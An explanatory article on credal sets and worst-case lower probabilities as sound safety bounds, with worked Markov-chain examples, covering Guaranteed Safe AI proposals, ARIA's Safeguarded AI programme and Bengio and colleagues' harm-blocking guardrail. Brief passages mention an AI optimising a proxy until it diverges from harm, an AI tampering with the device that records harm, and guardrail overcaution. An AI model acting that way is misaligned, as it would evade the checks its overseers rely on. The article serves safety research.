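# Why worst-case lower probabilities give sound safety guarantees

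## Background: safety claims when the probabilities are not known

A probabilistic safety guarantee states how likely a system is to reach an unsafe state, such as a drone hitting a wall or a patient receiving a fatal dose. To calculate that risk exactly, an engineer needs a probability for every random influence on the system, but for most real systems nobody knows these probabilities. One remedy is to choose a set of probability distributions wide enough to include the right one, calculate the risk under each, and report the highest. If the set does include the right distribution, the real risk is no greater than the reported figure. Mathematicians call the theory of such sets imprecise probability. Control engineers and researchers in formal verification (the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and machines) use it to certify controllers, and some AI safety researchers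 want to use it to build guarantees for AI systems.

### Systems, trajectories and claims

In a stochastic system, the next state depends partly on chance. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings et al., 2026) uses the Dubins car, a standard simplified vehicle model in control theory. The car's state is its position on a 20-by-20 square and its heading. At each time step, a controller, or policy, maps the current state to an action, which consists of a speed and a change of steering angle. A small random error then disturbs the heading. The car has to reach a goal region without entering an obstacle or leaving the square.

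A trajectory is one complete run of the car, written as a sequence of states over time. Two runs from the same start under the same controller will usually differ because the random errors differ. The controller and the car together form a closed loop. Once the controller is fixed, the closed loop is a single random process in which every event has a definite probability. The unsafe event is the set of trajectories that enter a forbidden state within the first N steps, where N is called the horizon. A safety claim has the form "the probability of an unsafe trajectory within N steps is at most u".

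Such a claim holds for a particular controller, starting state and horizon. Lengthening the horizon can only add trajectories to the unsafe event, so a u that is correct for 100 steps may be too low for 1,000. The claim also doesn't guarantee the outcome of any single run, so a car with u = 0.1 may still crash on its first. Riccardi and colleagues instead guarantee that the car completes its task with probability at least λ, where λ = 0.9 in their running example. Their task includes reaching the goal as well as avoiding obstacles, and it has no time limit. To impose one, they add the step count to the state, a technique that will be useful below.

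### Chance and ignorance

The steering error in the Dubins car follows a bell curve whose width is known exactly. On a real car, engineers would have to estimate that width, and their estimate might be wrong, or right on dry tarmac and wrong on ice. Probability theory handles the steering error well because it is chance within a model. Doubt about the width is ignorance about which model is right. When there is no good basis for assigning probabilities to the candidate models, this ignorance is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

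*Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* (Halpern, 2018) shows that spreading probability evenly over the possibilities when nothing is known about them can lead to unjustified confidence. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, and we give heads a probability of 1/2 because nothing favours either side. If we also assume that the tosses are independent, the number of heads in a million tosses will lie between 498,000 and 502,000 with probability above 0.999. Someone who knows nothing about the coin has no grounds for being that sure, and in safety work such overconfidence is the dangerous direction of error. A Bayesian would instead put a probability distribution over the possible biases, which avoids the absurd conclusion but makes the answer depend on the distribution chosen.

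An alternative to choosing one probability distribution is to keep every one that is possible as far as anyone knows. These distributions form a credal set. The set is usually closed, meaning it contains its own boundary, and convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any distribution in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest.

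Halpern gives the example of a bag of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 70 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Let drawing a yellow marble stand for an accident. Every candidate distribution gives red probability 0.3, yellow some probability a between 0 and 0.7, and blue the remaining 0.7 − a. The lower probability of an accident is therefore 0 and the upper probability is 0.7. Halpern uses the gap between an event's upper and lower probabilities to measure ignorance about it. For red, both are 0.3, so the draw is random but there is no ignorance about red. Strictly, only 71 bags are possible, one for each whole number of yellow marbles. Filling in the values between them makes the set of distributions convex without changing the lower or upper probabilities, because a mixture of two distributions never gives an event a probability outside the range of the two.

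Safety in this example means drawing red or blue. Under any single distribution P, school probability gives P(safe) = 1 − P(unsafe). So whichever distribution makes the accident most likely also makes safety least likely, and for a credal set C

min over P in C of P(safe) = 1 − max over P in C of P(unsafe).

The lower probability of safety equals one minus the upper probability of the unsafe event. In the bag example, this is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, attained when the bag has no blue marbles. This relation, called conjugacy, holds whatever the shape of the credal set. If the set is not closed, a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound replace the minimum and maximum. An engineer can therefore restate "unsafe with probability at most u" as "safe with probability at least 1 − u", and vice versa, provided that both statements refer to the same credal set.

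The rule for adding the probabilities of mutually exclusive events also fails. Blue and yellow each have lower probability 0, yet "blue or yellow" has lower probability 0.7. Their upper probabilities are 0.7 each, which add up to 1.4, although the true probability of "blue or yellow" is 0.7. Adding lower probabilities can therefore underestimate the probability that one of the events happens, and adding upper probabilities can overestimate it. When someone adds up the upper probabilities of several different accidents, the error is at least on the cautious side.

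An event's lower and upper probabilities also hold less information than the set of distributions they come from. Halpern compares a bag with at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles to a bag with exactly as many blue as yellow. Every event has the same lower probability in both bags, and the same upper probability. But if someone draws a marble and reports only that it is not red, the probability of blue becomes exactly 1/2 for the bag with equal numbers, while the lower probability of blue is 0 for the other bag. Analyzing a system that runs for many steps requires reasoning from what has already happened, so the analysis should keep the whole set.

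Philosophers mostly treat a credal set as a description of someone's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee, with each distribution representing one member's opinion. It also describes a distinction that the statistician Peter Walley stressed, between cases where a correct probability exists but is unknown and cases where there is no correct probability. The safety argument requires that a correct distribution exists and that the set contains it, because the worst case over the set is then a bound on the real risk. A set that accurately describes an expert's doubts may still leave out the correct distribution.

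### Markov models with intervals

Most calculations in this field use finite models. A Markov chain has finitely many states, and the probability distribution over the next state depends only on the current one. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions, so the distribution depends on both the current state and the action taken there. Fixing a policy settles every choice of action and leaves a Markov chain (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

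In an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), the transition probabilities are known only to lie in intervals. The standard definition, as in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), gives each combination of state, action and next state a lower and an upper bound between 0 and 1. The credal set for a state and action contains every distribution that respects all the bounds and adds up to 1. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, they can't always reach their upper bounds together. For example, if each of three next states has the interval from 0.2 to 0.6, only one of them can have probability 0.6, since the other two need at least 0.2 each.

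Suilen and colleagues present the resulting problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an imagined opponent, nature, picks the distribution that is worst for the agent. An IMDP's credal set is rectangular, meaning that nature's choice at one state and action does not restrict its choice at another. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024), a paper on software for solving these models, notes that fixing both the policy and nature's choices turns the IMDP into an ordinary Markov chain. Designers who want a guarantee look for the policy with the best worst case. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) also defines an optimistic version, in which the uncertainty resolves in the designer's favour, but a value calculated that way is not a safety bound.

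*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a robot crossing a road, which can be at the near side, the middle or the far side. In each of two moves, it tries to advance one point, and succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Let the state include the step count, and let the forbidden state be "in the middle after the second move". The robot ends there if exactly one of its moves succeeds. If the first move succeeds with probability p and the second with probability q, the risk is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. At the extreme values, this is 0.48 when both are 0.6, 0.42 when one is 0.6 and the other 0.9, and 0.18 when both are 0.9. The upper probability of the unsafe event is the largest of these, 0.48.

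That figure is both sound and tight. A bound is sound if the true value cannot violate it while the stated assumptions hold, and tight if some distribution in the credal set attains or approaches it. A bound of 1 is always sound but uninformative. An engineer who took the midpoint, 0.75, for both moves would report a risk of 0.375, which is not a sound bound because the real robot might succeed only 60% of the time.

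Sound but somewhat loose bounds lie between these, and the robot example gives two of them. The calculation above assumed that q is the same whether the robot makes its second move from the near side or from the middle. An IMDP drops that assumption, because its credal set is rectangular. Nature can then choose 0.6 for a robot in the middle, to keep it there, and 0.9 for a robot still on the near side, to bring it out into the traffic. The worst case rises to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.60, which is tight for the IMDP but loose for the original robot. A computational shortcut can loosen the bound further. Plain interval arithmetic bounds each term of the risk formula separately and gives 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72, as if p could be 0.9 in one term and 0.6 in the other. Liell-Cock and Staton offer an interval method of this general kind because exact enumeration takes twice as much computation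 with every added unknown probability, and they describe its bounds as "sound (but not necessarily tight)".

A bound is tight relative to the credal set, so it can still be well above the real risk. If the real robot succeeds 90% of the time, its risk is 0.18, and the tight bound of 0.48 is nearly three times that.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In AI safety the question comes up through a proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, since testers can miss failures and the conditions of use drift away from the conditions of the test. They want a quantitative guarantee relative to an explicit model of the world. Their formal definition starts from a set A of actions, a set S of world states and a set O of observations, and has four parts:

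- a policy π, which turns the history of observations and actions into a distribution over the next action;
- a world model m: S × A → 𝒫(Δ(O × S)), which returns, for each state and action, a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state;
- a safety specification ψ, which assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model;
- a verifier V, an algorithm that computes or estimates that number and returns a set of values between 0 and 1.

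The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's output for π and m lies in some permissible set. The world model may return a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions, with a single exact distribution as a special case. One intended use is for human behaviour, which nobody can model both legibly and accurately. The world model can give a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must then check the specification against all of them.

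The definition is looser than the name suggests. It does not fix how ψ turns a set of distributions into one number. The lower probability of safety is the natural choice, but an average would also fit the formula. The definition also does not require the verifier to be sound. Dalrymple and colleagues accept a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, and in harder cases also an estimate that converges on such a bound as computation grows. Such an estimate may be too low at any given moment. Most of the difficulty is in the further requirement, from their informal definition, that the world model should cover all relevant future effects of the AI system and, where feasible, overapproximate them. Overapproximating means including every behaviour of the real system and possibly others.

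They anticipate the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety strategy also rests on assumptions, just less explicit ones. This reply is fair but incomplete. Widening the credal set does help keep the bound true, but a set wide enough to cover every uncertainty may give an upper probability close to 1.

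### The Safeguarded AI programme

David Dalrymple took these ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, where he ran the £59m Safeguarded AI programme for almost three years. The programme's original thesis, from early 2024, aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a verified "gatekeeper".

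The plan has since changed considerably. In November 2025 ARIA dropped an £18m strand for specialised machine learning. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the past year's frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the capabilities planned for the strand to arrive without it. By the end of April 2026 he had handed the programme to Nora Ammann.

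In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18m into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and aims instead to make society more resilient through software, hardware and infrastructure that carry checkable proofs, with AI agents doing much of the proving. Applications start with cybersecurity, where ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight funded projects, on problems ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

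Credal sets are still part of the theory strand. Ammann wants a modelling language that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, and she lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way to widen the scope of formal methods. One of her examples of a specification is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, relative to doing nothing. But proofs about security-critical software often involve no probabilities, so the programme's first demonstrations will probably provide more evidence about AI-written proofs than about worst-case bounds over sets of distributions.

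## Why the worst case over a set bounds the true probability

A worst-case guarantee rests on a very short argument. Let K be the credal set, U the unsafe event and P* the distribution that really governs the closed loop. The argument needs three assumptions:

- Existence: the closed loop has a true distribution P* over its trajectories.
- Membership: P* belongs to K.
- Event: U is the set of trajectories that people actually want to avoid.

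Each distribution P in K gives a number P(U), and by membership P*(U) is one of these numbers. No number in a collection is below the smallest or above the largest, so

min over P in K of P(U) ≤ P*(U) ≤ max over P in K of P(U).

The proof doesn't require knowing which member of K is the true one or how plausible each member is, and it doesn't use independence, sample size or the shape of K. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. The highest probability of harm that any member predicts is an upper bound on the true probability, whichever member is correct. A majority vote can be wrong because the correct member may be in the minority.

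Since the logic is this simple, a wrong bound means that an assumption was false or that somebody miscalculated the maximum.

### Larger sets and mixtures

Adding distributions to K never lowers the maximum or raises the minimum. An engineer who is unsure whether a model belongs in K can therefore include it, and at worst the interval widens. Removing a model is riskier because it may be the true one.

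A calculation that overestimates the maximum probability over K still gives a sound upper bound. Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, recommends simple formulas whose errors only widen the bounds when exact bounds take too long to compute, since their conclusions are "always valid but less precise". He is less favourable to approximations that can err in either direction. Searching K for dangerous models can err only by underestimating the maximum, and the worst of a thousand random members may be far from the worst in K.

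As with the bag of marbles in the background section, filling in the mixtures, which turns K into its convex hull, changes neither bound. An event's probability is linear in the distribution: if P gives weight λ to P₁ and 1 − λ to P₂, then

P(U) = λP₁(U) + (1 − λ)P₂(U).

When K has finitely many corners, it is therefore enough to check those. Walley's example is a football match in which a win has probability at most 1/2, a win is at least as probable as a draw, and a draw is at least as probable as a loss. Written as (win, draw, loss), the distributions that fit these judgements form a triangle with corners (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). So the probability of a win lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and that of a loss between 0 and 1/3.

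A mixture can lack a property that every original member had. Suppose two sensors fail independently, each with probability 1/3 under one model and 2/3 under another. The chance that both fail is then 1/9 or 4/9. In the equal mixture of the two models, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each sensor fails with probability 1/2, but both fail with probability 5/18 rather than 1/4, so the failures are not independent. Because 5/18 lies between 1/9 and 4/9, adding the mixture to the set does not change the bounds on a double failure. For quantities that are not linear in the distribution, such as a variance, the mixture's value can fall outside the range of the original members' values.

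### Which bound certifies safety

Suppose a regulator will accept a risk of at most t. If the upper probability of the unsafe event is at or below t, the system meets the requirement whichever model in K is true. If the lower probability is above t, every model in K puts the risk above t, which proves the system unsafe under the same three assumptions. If t falls between the two, the system has not been certified, but it has not been shown to be unsafe either. Better evidence or a redesign might settle the matter.

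A small lower probability of the unsafe event means only that at least one model in K assigns that event a small probability, so it doesn't certify that the system is safe. Adding to K a model in which accidents never happen would make the lower probability of an accident 0 for every system, however badly built.

By conjugacy, the corresponding figure for safety is the lower probability. A lower probability of 0.8 guarantees that the system is safe with probability at least 0.8, whereas an upper probability of 0.99 is compatible with a system that fails most of the time.

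### Averaging and maximising

If three models of the same system give the unsafe event probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.2, their equal-weight average is about 0.077 and their maximum is 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the system passes if judged by the average but fails if judged by the maximum. If the third model is true, the real risk is twice the tolerance and about 2.6 times the average.

If the system ran a thousand times, it would fail about 10, 20 or 200 times, depending on which of the three models is true. The average, about 77, is not the expected number of failures under any of them. Averaging would give the correct failure rate for a large fleet in which each model correctly described a third of the vehicles, because those proportions would be facts about the fleet. For a single system with one unknown true model, the weights in the average only express how plausible someone finds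 each model.

A weighted average can still understate the risk when the weights are better informed. If evidence reduces the third model's weight to 5% and the other two share the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.024. This may be a sensible estimate, but if the third model is true, the average now understates the risk by a factor of more than eight. A weighted average never exceeds the maximum, and it is a sound bound only when the true model's risk is no higher than the average.

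If the first model is true, the maximum of 0.2 overstates the risk by a factor of twenty, and a good system may go unused.

### When an assumption fails

The existence assumption fails where it makes no sense to speak of a correct probability, which Walley thinks is true of most problems. He interprets lower and upper probabilities as betting rates. The lower probability of an event is the highest rate at which someone will bet on it. The assumption is easy to defend for sensor noise or component failures, which engineers can observe repeatedly under similar conditions, but harder to defend for a one-off political crisis.

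The true distribution may be outside the set because nobody thought to include it. It can also move outside the set after deployment. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they are used to them, so that a failure rate measured earlier no longer applies. If a fourth model is true and gives a risk of 0.35, the bound of 0.2 from the three-model example is wrong.

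If P* is outside K, but some member of K differs from it by at most d on the probability of every event, then the real risk is at most the upper probability plus d. For a system that runs for many steps, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an argument that leads to a value for d. Suppose that a policy provably satisfies its specification for n steps relative to a model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. They conclude that the policy will satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model is right for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, for two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on, and the proof applies until the first error.

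With ε = 0.001, (1 − ε)ⁿ is about 0.905 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 1,000. Keeping it at 0.99 over 1,000 steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. If the risk under the model is at most u, the real risk is at most u + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For u = 0.05, ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is about 0.145.

The multiplication is valid only if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. A bound on the overall error rate per step is not enough. Suppose that in every run of 1,000 steps the model is wrong at exactly one step, chosen at random. The error rate per step is 0.001, and the formula gives 0.37, but the chance of an error-free run is zero. If ε bounds only the overall error rate, the safe lower bound is 1 − nε, which here is also zero.

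Somebody also has to justify ε. Ice on the road makes a dry-road model wrong at every step, rather than at one step in a thousand, and the remedy is to include icy roads in K.

The event assumption can be relaxed so that the event V in the model may include harmless trajectories, as long as it includes all of U. Then P*(U) ≤ P*(V), and the upper probability of V still bounds the real risk. For example, an engineer can count any approach within a metre of a wall as a crash. Dalrymple and colleagues list such conservative conditions, which are sufficient but not necessary for safety, among the ways to write a specification.

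If V leaves out part of U, the bound does not cover that part. This is a serious difficulty for a concept like harm, which designers often replace with something easier to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such a proxy may follow harm closely in ordinary conditions but diverge from it once an AI system optimises for the proxy. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one about when harm occurs and one about when a device records harm. While the device works, both theories predict the same data, so observation cannot show which is correct. They suggest keeping both in the set. If the correct theory counts tampering with the device as harm, the maximum probability of harm can then be high even for the first attempt at tampering.

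### Letting data choose the set

Bengio and colleagues want a guardrail that checks an AI system's proposed actions and blocks those with too high a probability of harm. Their credal set comes from Bayesian learning. Each theory starts with a prior weight. Its posterior weight after some observations is proportional to the prior weight times the probability of those observations under that theory.

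The first bound assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the theories are distinct and at most countably many, and that the true theory has a prior weight above zero. The bound uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. With probability 1, there is a number N such that after N or more observations, this theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true one. This is because the true theory eventually has the largest posterior weight, so another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts a higher probability of harm. The theorem gives no value for N, so an engineer never knows whether the bound already holds.

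The second bound holds from the start and allows observations that depend on one another. Rank the theories by posterior weight after t observations. Keep each theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, and call the resulting set Kₜ. Let w be the prior weight of the true theory τ*, with w > 0. The proposition states that if 0 < α < δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all contexts x,

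P(harm | data, τ*, x) ≤ max over τ in Kₜ of P(harm | data, τ, x).

The context x contains the current situation and the action under consideration.

The proof tracks the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight, which does not increase on average if the data come from the true theory. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this inverse ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δw. Since Kₜ contains every theory with weight at least α, the true theory stays in the set, and the argument from the beginning of this section applies.

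The true theory's membership in the set now follows from a new assumption about the prior. The designer must have given the true theory some prior weight, and must know a lower limit for that weight to choose α. If w is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, α has to be below 0.0005. Any theory with a posterior weight of 0.0005 then stays in the set and may determine the bound.

The paper's appendix gives an example in which the true theory has no prior weight. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any weight put the probability of heads at, say, 0.3 or 0.7. As the tosses accumulate, the posterior keeps swinging between the two theories, and each at times holds almost all the weight. Suppose heads means harm. Whenever the 0.3 theory is far enough ahead, the selection rule discards the other and gives a bound of 0.3, although the true probability is 0.5. Ignoring the data and keeping both theories would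 give a bound of 0.7, which is sound because, for a single toss, a fair coin is an equal mixture of the two.

Bengio and colleagues also tested their guardrails in a simulation. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten slot-machine arms, and the machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold. With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the posterior. The agent started with equal weight on 1,024 possible payout rules, so the proposition guarantees the bound with 95% probability only if α is below about 0.00005. An α that small makes the guardrail overcautious, and the paper lists limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

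### Is the worst case arbitrary or too pessimistic?

Many Bayesians think that using sets of distributions is a mistake. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, argued that statistical inference rests on probability alone. *What are imprecise probabilities good for?*, the slides for a round table at CIMI, a mathematics centre in Toulouse, quotes him as saying of Walley's pairs of upper and lower values that "the complication seems unnecessary". Lindley had never met a case where ordinary probability was inadequate and such pairs solved the problem. He added that probability already contains a measure of its own precision.

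A Bayesian facing the three models can report that the risk is 0.2 with probability one third, instead of reporting only 0.077. That statement is honest and useful, but it is a guarantee only if the one third is right. Equal weights for three models usually reflect only a lack of reasons to prefer one of them.

A sharper objection is that if a precise probability is arbitrary, so is a precise boundary between the distributions inside K and those outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the regress that follows, in which one could ask for a set of sets, or for a probability distribution over the members of K. If that distribution is used to make decisions in the usual Bayesian way, it reduces the set to a single weighted average. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is to add only as much complexity as the problem needs.

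Walley's reply, which is more helpful for safety, is that lower and upper probabilities don't have to be the narrowest possible. One can say that Aristotle lived between 400 and 300 BC without claiming that either date is exact. Widening the range to 410 BC would do no harm, because a bound, unlike a single estimate, only has to be far enough out. Walley also argues that picking a single distribution is itself arbitrary. A popular method takes the most evenly spread distribution that fits the evidence. In the football example, this gives 1/3 to each result, just as it would if nobody had made any judgements. If a win were the accident, 1/3 would be the lowest risk that fits the judgements, but the risk could be as high as 1/2. The philosopher Isaac Levi similarly held that the evidence can make any precise figure "unwarranted and arbitrary".

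This answers the objection about soundness, but not when a decision depends on where the edge is. Dropping the third model from the example lowers the bound from 0.2 to 0.02 and reverses the verdict, so somebody has to decide whether to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* describes a proposal by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, who rate each distribution for reliability and consider only those above a threshold that depends on the circumstances. The cut-off α in Bengio and colleagues' second bound plays a similar role, and has the advantage of corresponding to a stated chance of error if the prior assumption holds.

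The complaint that worst-case bounds are too pessimistic is partly about how people apply them. In a puzzle that the philosopher Adam Elga popularized, a coin has a completely unknown bias. One bet loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and another does the reverse. Each bet has a worst-case expected value of −10, so a cautious person who considers them separately refuses both, even though together they pay 5 whatever happens. The worst case for the pair is better than the sum of the separate worst cases because no single bias is the worst for both bets. A safety analysis that bounds each hazard separately and adds the results can be too pessimistic for the same reason. Coarse state grids loosen the bounds further.

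Some of the pessimism reflects real ignorance, which only evidence can reduce, and even evidence may fail if the initial set is too wide. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, argues that in certain cases representing belief by a set of probability functions makes inductive learning impossible. Suppose there are two hypotheses and the first may have any prior probability from 0 to 1. Bayes' rule leaves priors of 0 and 1 unchanged, and every value in between remains possible, so the posterior still ranges from 0 to 1 however strong the evidence. Walley accepts this as a consequence of claiming complete ignorance, but points out that nearly complete ignorance can lead to reasonable conclusions. If the prior ranges from 0.01 to 0.99 and the evidence is 1,000 times more probable under the first hypothesis, the posterior ranges from about 0.91 to almost 1.

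Probability intervals usually shrink as data come in. The CIMI slides use this as part of their answer to Lindley, and engineers who estimate transition intervals from samples rely on it. But new information can also widen an interval, an effect called dilation. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether a certain statement is true. Someone who knows writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. Before the toss, heads has probability exactly 1/2. The coin then lands with the statement facing up, so it shows heads only if the statement is true. The probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1.

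## Carrying the bound from one step to a whole trajectory

The upper probability of an unsafe trajectory is a maximum over a set of distributions on trajectories. Searching this set directly soon becomes impossible, since even ten states give ten billion possible ten-step trajectories from a given start. Engineers also seldom have evidence about whole trajectories, but they can usually estimate how likely each next state is, given the current one. A calculation that works backwards from the horizon turns these one-step estimates into a bound for the whole trajectory.

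### The backward recursion

Fix a controller, and suppose the closed loop has finitely many states. For each state x, let K(x) be a credal set of distributions over the next state. Write uₙ(x) for the bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps from x. With no steps left, u₀(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise. With n + 1 steps left, uₙ₊₁(x) is again 1 if x is unsafe, and for every other state

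uₙ₊₁(x) = max over p in K(x) of Σ p(y) uₙ(y),

where the sum runs over all next states y. Unsafe states keep the value 1 because a trajectory that has entered one counts as unsafe whatever happens later. To get the lower probability of the unsafe event, replace the maximum by a minimum. A designer who has not yet chosen the controller puts a minimum over actions in front of the maximum, and picks the action whose worst case is mildest.

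The proof that uₙ bounds the real risk needs the membership assumption to hold at every step. Whatever has happened so far, the true distribution over the next state must belong to K(x), where x is the current state. The claim is that after any history ending in x, the true probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next n steps is at most uₙ(x).

For n = 0 the two numbers are equal. Suppose the claim holds for n, and take a history that ends in a safe state x. Let p* be the true distribution over the next state y. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within n + 1 steps is the average, weighted by p*, of the probabilities of reaching one within n steps from each y. Each of these probabilities is at most uₙ(y), so their average is at most Σ p*(y) uₙ(y). Since p* is in K(x), this sum is at most the maximum over K(x), which is uₙ₊₁(x).

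The argument still holds if p* changes between visits to x or depends on the whole history, so the real system need not be a Markov chain. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves the general version. Its recursion bounds every stochastic process whose one-step distributions stay in the local sets, including processes with memory.

The local sets must cover the effects of that memory. Suppose brake wear raises a car's chance of skidding from some state to 0.4 after a thousand stops, but the interval for that state only goes up to 0.3. The induction then fails at the first step where the chance exceeds 0.3. The engineer can widen the interval or add brake wear to the state.

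### An example in full

Consider a machine with a normal state S, a warning state W and an unsafe state U. From S it moves to W with a probability between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise stays in S. From W it moves to U with a probability between 0.05 and 0.3, and otherwise returns to S. The recursion gives these values:

| Steps left | Upper, from S | Upper, from W | Lower, from S | Lower, from W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
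| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.108 | 0.342 | 0.0095 | 0.05475 |

With one step left, the machine can't reach U from S, and it reaches U from W with probability at most 0.3. With two steps left, the worst case from S is to move to W with probability 0.2 and then to U with probability 0.3, which gives 0.06. With three steps left, the machine either moves from S to W, where two steps remain and the bound is 0.3, or stays in S, where the bound is 0.06. The worst case is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.108. The lower bound on this probability is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095.

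So the probability of reaching U within three steps lies between 0.0095 and 0.108, and the lower probability of safety is 1 − 0.108 = 0.892. We can check the upper bound by listing trajectories, since only two lead from S to U within three steps. The machine can go straight to W and then U, or wait one step in S first. With probabilities 0.2 and 0.3 at every step, these trajectories have probabilities 0.06 and 0.048, which add up to 0.108, so a single fixed model attains the bound.

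Over 100 steps, the same calculation gives a range from about 0.36 to 0.995. With no time limit, both ends are 1, because the machine eventually reaches U under every model in the set.

### Solving the inner maximisation

In this example each state has only two possible successors, so the worst case puts as much weight as possible on the more dangerous one. For states with more successors, Suilen and colleagues describe a method that only requires sorting the successors by value. To compute an upper probability of harm, the method first gives every successor its lower bound. It then adds the remaining probability to the successor with the highest value until that successor reaches its upper bound, then to the next highest, and so on until no probability is left.

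Suppose three successors have values 0.4, 0.1 and 0, with probability intervals [0.1, 0.5], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.7]. The lower bounds add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 to assign. Adding 0.4 to the first successor raises its probability to its upper bound of 0.5. Adding the remaining 0.2 to the second raises its probability to 0.4, and the third stays at 0.1. The maximum expected value is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24. No other distribution does better, because any change would move probability from a successor with a higher value to one with a lower value.

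The sort must be repeated at every state and every step because the order of the values can change as the horizon gets longer.

### Rectangularity and its price

The recursion handles one state at a time, so it cannot use any link between the probabilities at different states. A rectangular credal set has no such links, so this does not loosen the bound. For other credal sets, the bound is still sound but may be loose.

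Suppose a sensor reads high with an unknown probability θ between 0.2 and 0.8, and low otherwise. The readings are independent once θ is fixed, and an accident needs a high reading followed by a low one. The true risk is θ(1 − θ), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at θ = 0.5. The recursion gives the states "before the first reading" and "after a high reading" separate credal sets, so it can use θ = 0.8 for the first reading and θ = 0.2 for the second. Its upper bound on the risk is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With a tolerance of 0.3, the system would fail certification even though it is safe enough for every possible θ.

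Such errors multiply. If an accident requires five high–low pairs in a row, its true maximum probability is 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, while the recursion gives 0.64⁵, or about 0.107. The analysis of the road-crossing robot in the background section loses precision in the same way, as do analyses in which separate components share an unknown.

The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) define the rectangular extension of a set as the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The recursion uses only the local sets, which are the same for a set and its extension, so it gives the worst case over the extension for both. This is also a sound bound for the original set, because the extension contains it.

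An engineer who knows about the link can recover much of the lost precision by splitting the range of θ. For θ between 0.2 and 0.5, the recursion gives at most 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and for θ between 0.5 and 0.8 it gives at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The true θ is in one of the two halves, so 0.4 is a sound bound. Pieces of width 0.1 lower the bound to 0.30, and pieces of width 0.01 lower it to 0.255. But the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of shared unknowns. At width 0.01, one unknown requires 60 pieces, two require 3,600 and three require 216,000.

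Researchers don't agree on a single definition of rectangularity. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews three. The most relevant here is Shapiro's, which calls a set rectangular if the worst case over whole trajectories equals the result of taking the worst case step by step, that is, if the recursion is tight.

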